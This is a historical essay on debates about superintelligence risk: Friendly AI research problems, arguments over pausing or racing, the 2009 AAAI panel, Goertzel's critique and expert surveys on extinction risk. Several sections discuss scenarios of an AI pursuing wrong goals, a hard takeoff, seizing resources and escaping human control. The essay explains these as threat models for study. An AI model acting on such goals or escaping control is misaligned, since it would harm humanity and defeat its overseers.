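Hurrying to build the machine, or winning a race to build it, only makes sense if the machine turns out well. Confining it might work for a time, but its makers would have to trust it before they could get much use out of it. Most of the early writers also thought a halt was impossible, so every option they had left depended on the machine's goals. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky added that work on those goals would be useful whether AI improved suddenly or slowly. If it improved slowly, people could still teach other developers what they had learned. By contrast, a plan that relied on slow progress would fail completely if progress was sudden.

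Yudkowsky had earlier called this approach "selective support", which meant picking the technology you want and trying to speed it up. It does some good even with few supporters, whereas a law does nothing until it has enough votes to pass. Once he decided he was not ready to write code, the approach became a research programme on three main problems.

One problem was how a machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself. Bostrom and Omohundro had argued that it would try to keep them, and the Singularity Institute illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. But the machine also has to recognise which changes would alter its goals. If it makes a million successive changes to its code, each with a one in a million chance of corrupting its goals, the goals have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. For a 99 per cent chance, the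 risk from each change must be about one in a hundred million.

Testing can hardly establish such a low figure, so Yudkowsky hoped for something closer to mathematical proof. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to this. It implies that a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. A machine that acts only on proofs therefore cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons by the same rules.

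Another problem was how an agent should choose, the subject of decision theory. Yudkowsky was especially interested in Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Your choice can't change what is in the closed box, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.

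This matters for AI because another program may be able to predict what a machine will do by reading its code. A machine that considers only what its choice can still cause will take both boxes. But if it learns about the predictor in advance, it will have reason to rewrite itself into a machine that takes one. Programmers who had checked how it made decisions would then no longer understand its decision-making. Around 2009 and 2010, Yudkowsky and the cryptographer Wei Dai each proposed a decision theory under which the machine would take one box from the start, so it would have no need to change itself.

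The remaining problem was to specify good values. Yudkowsky tried to do this with coherent extrapolated volition. Bostrom thought people might not need to settle exactly how to divide the benefits, because even a tiny share could be enough to give anyone a very long and good life. He worried more about a "false utopia", a future that looks desirable now but in which people have irreversibly lost something essential.

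The Singularity Institute published detailed agendas on these problems only after 2010. This work suits a machine whose makers write its goals and rules of reasoning in code they understand, so a proof about an ideal reasoner is little help in understanding today's trained models. The problem of values remains much more relevant, since someone must still decide what to train a model to do.

Some people in the same circle doubted the plan at the time. In 2004 Dai suggested that the Institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to make people more intelligent. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) argued that the plan was a mistake even if the technical problem had turned out to be easy. A small team could not be confident that it had found every hidden flaw, so it would be reckless to switch the machine on, and a cautious team would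 never do so, which made the plan pointless. The plan would also have given a few people enormous power that most of the world had not agreed to.

One commenter replied that the plan was very bad but that every alternative was worse, since a large international project would have most of the same faults. Another, who knew MIRI's researchers well, remembered them as mainly doing research and trying to build a field, not preparing to launch a machine of their own. But Yudkowsky wrote plainly in 2001 that the Institute meant to build one. Dai's argument is strong against that aim but much weaker against studying the problem and publishing the results.

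### How the advice on pace changed

Yudkowsky now supports a course much like the one he called impossible in 2001. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and his colleague Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. The book's online supplement, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, repeats his old answer to worries about a race on a larger scale, saying that developers understand their systems so poorly that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people win. It adds that stopping "might not even be all that hard".

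The hardware has changed since Yudkowsky pictured a hacker in a basement. The most capable models now come from a few companies with enormous data centres, which inspectors could find. His old worry still applies to algorithms, because better ones could let people build dangerous systems with much less equipment. That may be why the proposed ban also covers research. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky and Soares appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

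Bostrom's views on how fast to develop superintelligence have varied with whose interests he counts. In another paper from 2003, he showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for someone who gives equal weight to all future people, if it lowered existential risk. In his 2026 paper, he considers only people alive now. He assumes they have about 40 years left on average, but could expect about 1,400 if a superintelligence cured ageing. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching gives them a longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If a superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

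The choice changes if people can also delay the launch. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. If a launch has an 80 per cent chance of going well, a year's delay lowers each person's chance of reaching the long life beyond it by about 0.025 × 0.8, or 2 percentage points. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as safety research cuts the risk of a bad launch by more than 2 percentage points a year. The best delay in most of Bostrom's cases is a few years at most, though it is longer when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He often favours moving quickly to a capable system and then pausing briefly before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

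Assuming a constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to less than 1 per cent of the world's population a year, a rate that is low because most people are still fairly young. At that rate, a pause would be worthwhile even if research reduced the risk much more slowly.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom had warned that he was leaving out important factors, including the view that future generations count. On that view, the deaths during a ten-year pause are still a terrible loss, but extinction would also prevent every life that might have followed, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify the pause.

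## How AI researchers answered, and what surveys found

Few of the people who argued about halting, confining or hurrying superintelligence worked in mainstream AI research, and most AI researchers ignored them. In 2008 the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a panel of leading researchers to consider, among other things, whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel thought this unlikely. Over the next few years Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, attacked the Singularity Institute's main claim, and several groups tried to measure expert opinion with surveys.

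### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, commissioned the study, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel had 25 members, including the two chairs. The others included Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, whose team's driverless car had won a desert race in 2005; Andrew Ng, who later cofounded the Google Brain project; and the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden.

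On its web page about the study, AAAI cited Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity, along with Asimov's laws and popular films about people losing control of machines. It wanted the panel to respond to these concerns, separate myths from real possibilities, and consider whether researchers needed guidelines. Some members thought the public had come to see the subject as urgent, partly because of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

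The panel had three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on the pace of AI and the loss of control, and David Waltz chaired the one on ethics and law. Milind Tambe led the third, which AAAI had listed as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". When the chairs published their results, its subject had apparently become "shorter-term challenges", and the chairs gave no estimate of when any disruptive advance might come.

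After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of their DNA research, during the moratorium that Dyson later held up to Joy as an example. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous setting for a reflective meeting, though they also liked the association with the 1975 meeting. They saw no further resemblance, because the biologists had needed to respond urgently to a sudden new ability to alter genes, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own scientists called "somewhat disappointing".

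Their interim report, published that August, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". McAllester's subgroup advised AI scientists to tell the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to nearer problems.

The members nevertheless agreed that it would be valuable to develop better ways of "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and to work out how likely and dangerous each version was.

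The other subgroups wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and smoother ways to pass control between a machine and a person. They considered who should pay when an autonomous system causes costly harm that nobody foresaw, and how people might react to machines that seem to care about them but have no feelings. They also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns, though Horvitz and Selman knew of no such efforts yet.

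The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) gave readers a different impression. It began with a robot that could open doors and plug itself in, computer viruses that nobody could stop, and drones that came close to killing autonomously. It also reported that the researchers at Asilomar generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. Horvitz told the newspaper that "technologists are replacing religion", which suggests that he saw talk of the singularity partly as faith.

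### The panel's reasons

The interim report advised scientists to share the rationale for their comfort, but it did not give that rationale. The closest it came was the remark about slow progress. Slow progress is some evidence about when machines will match people, but it doesn't address Good's argument, which is about what happens after they do.

The report also left out the possibility that a machine could do harm by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro had all published on by 2008. Its summary of popular fears covers utopias, robot rebellions in novels and films, and a general loss of control. Rejecting stories about rebellious robots does not answer the paperclip example.

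The advice was also somewhat inconsistent. If researchers still needed to define an intelligence explosion, it is hard to see how they could be confident enough to reassure the public that one was unlikely. They also disagreed more than the phrase "overall skepticism" suggests. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on these questions, told the Computational Complexity blogger in July 2009 that machines would definitely outthink people eventually, possibly within the next couple of decades.

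The panel's conclusion had more influence than its reasoning justified, because it came from so many respected scientists. In the panel's defence, earlier forecasts of human-level machines had failed, so AI researchers could reasonably expect anyone forecasting something unprecedented to provide the evidence. The interim report was also only a few pages, too short for a long argument.

People who took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously noticed the gap. One of them, who had missed the report when it appeared, complained that they could find nothing from the panel justifying its position. A fuller reply came in 2012, when a book on the singularity reprinted the report as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) with comments by Vinge and the machine learning researcher Itamar Arel. Arel thought the report reflected the field's disappointment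 at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, and mentioned deep learning as a promising idea from neuroscience. He wrote that simply dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

Vinge was much milder. He agreed with the panel about improving how people and computers work together, which he considered the most important way to get a good outcome. He also thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity as people did about climate change, because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

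Arel guessed well about deep learning, and many researchers now take the possibility of an explosion seriously. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies stated that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that AI's abilities would grow faster than people could understand or control. The signers include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a cofounder of Anthropic. They know far more about recent systems than the panel could, but they work for companies that benefit when people believe their products are powerful. The panel was also right to worry about malware. In a comment on the statement, the security researcher Dawn Song wrote that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software.

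### Machine ethics and Friendly AI

Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, found it interesting that nobody from the machine ethics community had been at Asilomar. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically, and AAAI had held a symposium on it in November 2005. People in machine ethics were asking different questions from those working on Friendly AI, though the two areas are easy to confuse.

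At the 2005 symposium, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented a program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The user lists the available actions and the people each would affect. For each person, the user enters how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, from 2 down to −2, how many days it would last, and how probable it is. Jeremy multiplies the three numbers for each person, adds up the products, and recommends the action with the highest total. For example, an action with a 50 per cent chance of giving two people a mild pleasure for three days scores 2 × 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. An action certain to give one person a strong pleasure for two days scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, so Jeremy recommends the second.

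Jeremy does much the same calculation as an expected utility maximiser, but it is harmless because a person supplies every number and then decides whether to take the advice. The machines that worried Yudkowsky would generate the possible actions, estimate the numbers, act on the answer, and perhaps rewrite the formula, all on their own.

*Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, was the best-known work on machine ethics. They pointed out that computers far short of human intelligence already made decisions with moral consequences. Designers can build in the right responses if they can foresee every situation, but otherwise the machine itself needs some ability to notice what is morally important. Wallach and Allen compared "top-down" methods, which program a machine with an ethical theory or a set of rules, with "bottom-up" methods, in which it learns from experience somewhat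 as a child does. They thought a good design would probably need both.

Machine ethicists asked how a machine could make acceptable moral decisions in its assigned job. Yudkowsky asked how people could give the right goals to a machine far more capable than they are, and be sure it would keep them as it changed. An answer to either question may not help with the other. A hospital robot might handle every case its designers thought of, but its rules might still lead to disaster if nothing limited what it could do. And a proof that a machine will always keep its goals doesn't establish whether it should respect a patient's refusal of treatment.

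Friendly AI also reached students through a textbook. In December 2009, four months after the panel's interim report, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the most widely used textbook in the field. This edition was the first to mention Friendly AI. It cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but recognize that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change over time. It also mentioned Omohundro's example of a dangerous chess program. The passage was short, in a book of more than a thousand pages, and didn't commit Russell and Norvig to Yudkowsky's conclusions, but it treated the problem as one that engineers might work on.

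### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel shared many of the Singularity Institute's hopes, and in 2008 the Institute helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. When he blogged about his latest work in 2010, many readers replied that they hoped it would fail, because they believed an AGI without a proof of Friendliness would kill everyone. One compared going ahead without being certain of safety to committing the Holocaust. In October, Goertzel answered in an essay that IEET, a technology ethics institute, also published.

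In Goertzel, *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, the "Scary Idea" is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe will very probably end the human race. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity. He objected to the claim that it probably would. He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for this, despite having at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, so he put one together himself:

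1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon come to have little respect for ours.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", the sudden leap that Hanson and Yudkowsky had called "foom", is fairly likely.
4. A hard takeoff is very likely to end badly unless the machine began with a provably Friendly design.

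Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether enough intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. He rejected the second, that human values are fragile, because they have changed a great deal over history and already take many forms, which made them seem robust to him. But Yudkowsky meant that leaving out a single value could easily ruin the rest, which can be true even if people's values survive centuries of change. In a 2009 essay he imagined a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom, which might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever.

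On the third premise, Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual, so people would have warning. He had no firm opinion about the fourth premise. He thought the outcome would depend on features of the machine that researchers could discover only by experimenting with early systems.

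Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would have to assume that current physics is correct, and physicists revise their theories. It would also need a mathematically exact definition of "safe" or "Friendly", and people understand these ideas mostly through feeling and experience. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

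Goertzel proposed that researchers build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters. They would study how these systems behaved and develop a theory of AGI ethics from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He worried much more about "nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff. He also thought that delay would harm people, since AGI could help cure diseases, and joked that those who held it back for speculative reasons were "killing my grandma".

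Some of the Institute's supporters answered that Goertzel's disagreement with them was smaller than he thought. They argued that if he expected his machine to settle on the right goals before it became too powerful to correct, he was trying to build a Friendly AI, and the dispute was about whether his method would work. Another reader was puzzled that Goertzel called it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything we value, yet did not understand why his project alarmed people. Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, resumed the argument in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), which starts with what they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course in general.

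Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument was fair. By 2010 its pieces were spread over hundreds of blog posts, Yudkowsky's chapter, and papers by Bostrom and Omohundro. Chalmers had set out the case for expecting an intelligence explosion, but had not argued that it would end in disaster. But Goertzel's own version of the argument leaves out Omohundro's reason for thinking that a machine merely indifferent to people would take the resources they need.

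His distinction between a possible disaster and a likely one is also important, but it doesn't settle what to do. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an AGI's goals will be wrong by default, a 70 per cent chance of a hard takeoff if they are, and a 70 per cent chance that this kills everyone. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 34 per cent. They would reject the Scary Idea, because they don't think disaster is very likely, but they would still have a very strong reason to want the problem solved before AGI is built.

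Goertzel named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil as thinkers who knew the Institute's view and didn't accept the Scary Idea. This seems right about Bostrom's writings up to then, since they recommended building superintelligence carefully but soon. Five years later Bostrom was one of Goertzel's main opponents, and Goertzel (2015) criticised the arguments about existential risk in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* together with Yudkowsky's.

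AI research has since followed Goertzel's path more closely than the Institute's. Developers have no proof that their models are safe and learn about them by building and testing one after another. But his plan also depended on people deciding together whether to continue, and *Pacing the Frontier* warned that the world still lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately.

### Surveys at conferences

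Goertzel wrote that most AI researchers and futurists would find his plan sensible, and the panel also gave the impression of speaking for the field, but neither had surveyed its researchers. A few people had tried to before. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973. Of those who answered a question about machines ultimately taking over human affairs, about half considered the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial and a few called it overwhelming, so even then some people in the field worried about losing control.

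At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and 41 per cent chose "never". The next year Bruce Klein, who had worked for the Singularity Institute, ran an online poll about when AI would surpass people and received 888 answers. AI Impacts describes the respondents as "friends" of an unspecified kind.

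In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, held a conference on global catastrophic risks and asked participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported a median estimate of 5 per cent for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI. The median for extinction caused by nanotechnology weapons was also 5 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for all wars, 2 per cent for the worst engineered pandemic and 0.05 per cent for the worst natural pandemic. The median for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. In 2002 Bostrom had called 25 per cent the lowest reasonable estimate, though he had set no date.

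The median estimate was 5 per cent both for AI killing at least a billion people and for AI causing human extinction. For an engineered pandemic, the medians were 10 per cent and 2 per cent. The participants seem to have thought that a very large AI disaster would probably kill everyone, but that most people would survive a very large pandemic. That fits Bostrom's view that nobody would get a second chance with superintelligence.

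This survey is weak evidence about expert opinion, because people who travel to a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than their colleagues do. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't give the number of respondents. They also left out blank answers, which would make the published medians too high if some people left a box blank to mean zero.

For the next survey, *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned participants at AGI-09, a 2009 conference in Washington for researchers trying to build AGI. Ben Goertzel, one of the three, had founded the conference series. The Kurzweil Library's *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) reports 21 participants and lists four milestones: passing as human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third grader, doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing people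 altogether.

Half the respondents thought a machine had at least an even chance of having a third grader's abilities by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040, and doing Nobel-quality work by 2045. They disagreed strongly about timing and which milestone would come first, and their estimates of the risk to humanity varied widely. Most favoured combining several approaches to AI and doubted that massive funding would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches. With only 21 respondents, one or two answers can move a median by years. All of them had also chosen to attend a conference about a goal that most AI researchers had given up on, so they were probably unusually hopeful of reaching it.

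In January 2011 the Oxford institute polled another of its own conferences, on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that 35 people responded, about 41 per cent of those present. It defines human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need common sense, social skills or scientific creativity. The median estimate of when there would be an even chance of such a machine existing was 2050. Two respondents thought it was impossible.

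Participants divided 100 per cent among five possible outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and put most weight on the two extremes. Many individuals gave high probabilities to both, so the result wasn't a split between optimists and pessimists. The main arguments of the decade would also lead us to expect this pattern.

Only eight of the participants gave AI or robotics as their main field, and another eight worked in computer science or engineering more generally. Six were philosophers. As a small test of their judgement, the survey asked how likely IBM's Watson program was to beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The participants' median answer was 64.5 per cent, and Watson won. A single success shows little about forecasts for 2050, and Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and its reliability limited.

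### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, and Bostrom tried to survey a broader group. They chose a new term, "high-level machine intelligence", so that respondents would not connect the questions with any particular camp, and defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They received 170 responses from 549 invitations, a rate of 31 per cent.

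Their median dates were close to those of the AGI researchers, and earlier than those from the 2011 Oxford conference:

| Survey and milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009: Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI conference, 2009: Nobel-quality work | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Oxford conference, 2011: virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
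| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13: most professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The dates in the last row leave out everyone who answered "never", which was 4 per cent of respondents for the 50 per cent date and 16.5 per cent for the 90 per cent date. If Müller and Bostrom had counted "never" as later than any year, the 90 per cent median would have been later than 2075.

The respondents were then asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. Their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of its arrival, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty years. Most therefore doubted the very sudden leap that Yudkowsky had defended against Hanson, but expected superintelligence to follow within a few decades.

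The answers about the long-run effect on humanity depended heavily on who was answering:

| Group | Responses | "On balance bad" (average) | "Extremely bad" (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 13% | 8% |
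| All | 170 | 13% | 18% |

On their survey form, Müller and Bostrom described an "extremely bad" outcome as an existential catastrophe. They wrote in summary that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. But 115 of the 170 responses came from conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted. Among the most cited authors, the estimate for such an outcome was 21 per cent.

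Even the figure for the most cited authors is uncertain. Only 29 of the 100 responded, so one person changing an answer from 0 to 100 per cent would raise the average for "extremely bad" from 8 to more than 11 per cent. The other 71 may have had different opinions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had spoken at the conference on philosophy and theory, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI".

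To find out whether people who had not answered their survey held similar views, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them and pressed them to respond. Three did, and two of these expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than most of their group. This gave no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but three people are far too few to rule it out.

We also can't tell from an answer of "extremely bad" what the respondent feared, which could have been a machine with the wrong goals, a dictator with an obedient machine, or a war. The survey shows that many researchers took the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but not whether they accepted Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's explanation of how it would happen.

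### Larger surveys since 2023

More AI researchers had begun to discuss these risks publicly by 2014 and 2015, and later surveys reached thousands of them. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed people who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. It reported 2,778 replies, or 15 per cent of the working addresses. It asked for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered that question, the median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, which was higher because some people gave very high probabilities.

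*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a very different result from almost the same question, asked at a public event at Harvard. The audience's mean answer was 50.5 per cent before the event began. The wording, answer format and date differed slightly, but the main reason was probably that worried people had chosen to attend. This is a good reason not to read much into the conference surveys of 2008 to 2011.

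Thomas Dietterich, who had served on AAAI's 2008 panel, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of someone who already believed in existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that a machine better than people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dreyfus had made much the same complaint ten years earlier.

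For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) let people answer in their own words. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 replies. They believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. When they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent named existential risk and a further 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Respondents were fairly positive overall, and 87 per cent thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks.

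O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that most researchers see AI as a normal technology. They criticised the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they could predict the future, and for hiding how uncertain and varied their opinions are. But the two surveys are compatible, because people often worry more about a problem that is already happening than about an unlikely disaster, even a far worse one. Someone can think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity and still worry most about misinformation.

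Their survey has its own selection problem, since the replies they analysed came from only about 4 per cent of the people they invited. It also took place before AI agents were doing a substantial share of AI research, so some respondents may have changed their minds. The paper cites a separate survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

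In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The 2009 panel, by contrast, had advised reassuring the public. Those who favour a slowdown don't necessarily expect AI to pursue goals of its own, since they may instead fear unemployment, cyberattacks or the power of a few companies.

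## Organisations, forums and money

By 2011 a fair number of people gave disaster a noticeable probability when surveyed, but hardly any of them worked on preventing it. To do that full time, they needed donors to fund their salaries, somewhere to meet and a way to find colleagues. At the start of 2000 they had only a few mailing lists. Eleven years later the Singularity Institute was spending about $500,000 a year, Oxford had a research centre that studied AI among other dangers, and a conference and two blogs were bringing in new people.

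### An institute to build AI

The Singularity Institute grew out of a group that wanted superhuman AI sooner. In March 1999 Yudkowsky started a mailing list for people he called Singularitarians. On its web page, *LIST: Singularitarians*, he wrote that they wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". Membership was restricted. Members were supposed to discuss specific projects and pool their resources, and general debate about the future was off topic.

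On 1 January 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed a design for AI, a programming language called Flare, and an institute to handle the administration. On 27 July, he and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, incorporated the institute in the state of Georgia. The Atkinses provided its first funding. By September, Yudkowsky considered large parts of the plan obsolete.

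In April 2001 the Singularity Institute announced that it had received tax-exempt status, so American donors could deduct their gifts. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, posted the news as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. According to the post, the Singularity Institute was studying Friendly AI and beginning to "evangelize" it to other AI projects. Its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the AI that would become the first to surpass humans.

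The Singularity Institute was very small for several years. Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor, read its tax forms and published his findings on LessWrong in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He found that the Institute had paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005 and had only about $32,000 at the end of 2004. It began developing the Flare programming language in 2001 and gave it up in 2003.

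In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. He also planned a book on rationality to attract talented people. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, became advocacy director in April. The May issue of the Institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), had two items on fundraising campaigns, three on volunteers and one on the AI project.

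### When the Institute turned to safety

People give different dates for the Institute's turn from building AI quickly to making it safe. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* is a good index to the evidence because it links to the tax forms, on which American charities must state their main purpose. The Institute changed its answer twice:

| Tax years | Stated purpose |
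|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable and self-modifying AGI |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and details of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |

MIRI now states on its website that its founders wanted to accelerate progress towards AI smarter than people, although the forms alone suggest that the Institute had safety in mind from the beginning. According to the website, Yudkowsky recognised the problem of aligning such AI at some point between 2000 and 2003. MIRI's chief executive has since dated the shift to safety to around 2003, while other accounts place it in 2005, when the Institute began operating in Silicon Valley.

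These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A charity would ordinarily file its form for 2000 during 2001, when Yudkowsky was writing *Creating Friendly AI*, so the word "Friendly" may not date from the founding. The word also didn't mean he thought the problem was very hard. He changed his mind in late 2002, which fits the 2003 date for a change in the Institute's priorities.

The Institute's tax forms lagged behind, with no change to its stated purpose until 2007 and no mention of theory or a research community until 2010. Charities often copy such statements from one year to the next, so the forms are weak evidence of what the staff believed. The Institute had not given up on building AI, and in early 2011 its staff still described their work as preparation for a team that would build a Friendly AI.

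### Peter Thiel and the matching gifts

In February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people had become rich from the internet and were used to ambitious claims about technology. One of them was Peter Thiel, a cofounder of the payments company PayPal. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 he matched donations to the Institute up to $100,000. He joined its board of advisers before the campaign ended.

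A matching gift makes giving more attractive, because someone who gives $100 brings in $200. Small gifts also helped the Institute meet a legal requirement. US tax law normally requires a charity of this kind to receive about a third of its support from the public, and most of a very large gift does not count towards that third. The Institute could therefore accept more from Thiel if it also had many small donors.

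A larger campaign followed in May 2007. Boing Boing (2007), in *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"*, reported a $400,000 challenge, backed by Thiel, to fund a long-term research programme. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* attributes half of the matching money to him. Reinhart, whose figures came mostly from tax filings, listed only $125,000 from Thiel for 2007, so he may have paid the rest later or given less than the publicity implied. Robert Zahra gave $123,000 that year and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Together the three men gave $323,000, most of the Institute's donations.

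The money let the Institute pay its officers regular salaries from 2006. In 2007 it appointed Goertzel director of research, and Kurzweil joined its board of directors, according to Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007). Five years earlier, Yudkowsky had accused Kurzweil of missing the point of the singularity, but Kurzweil was famous and the Institute was trying to reach a wider audience.

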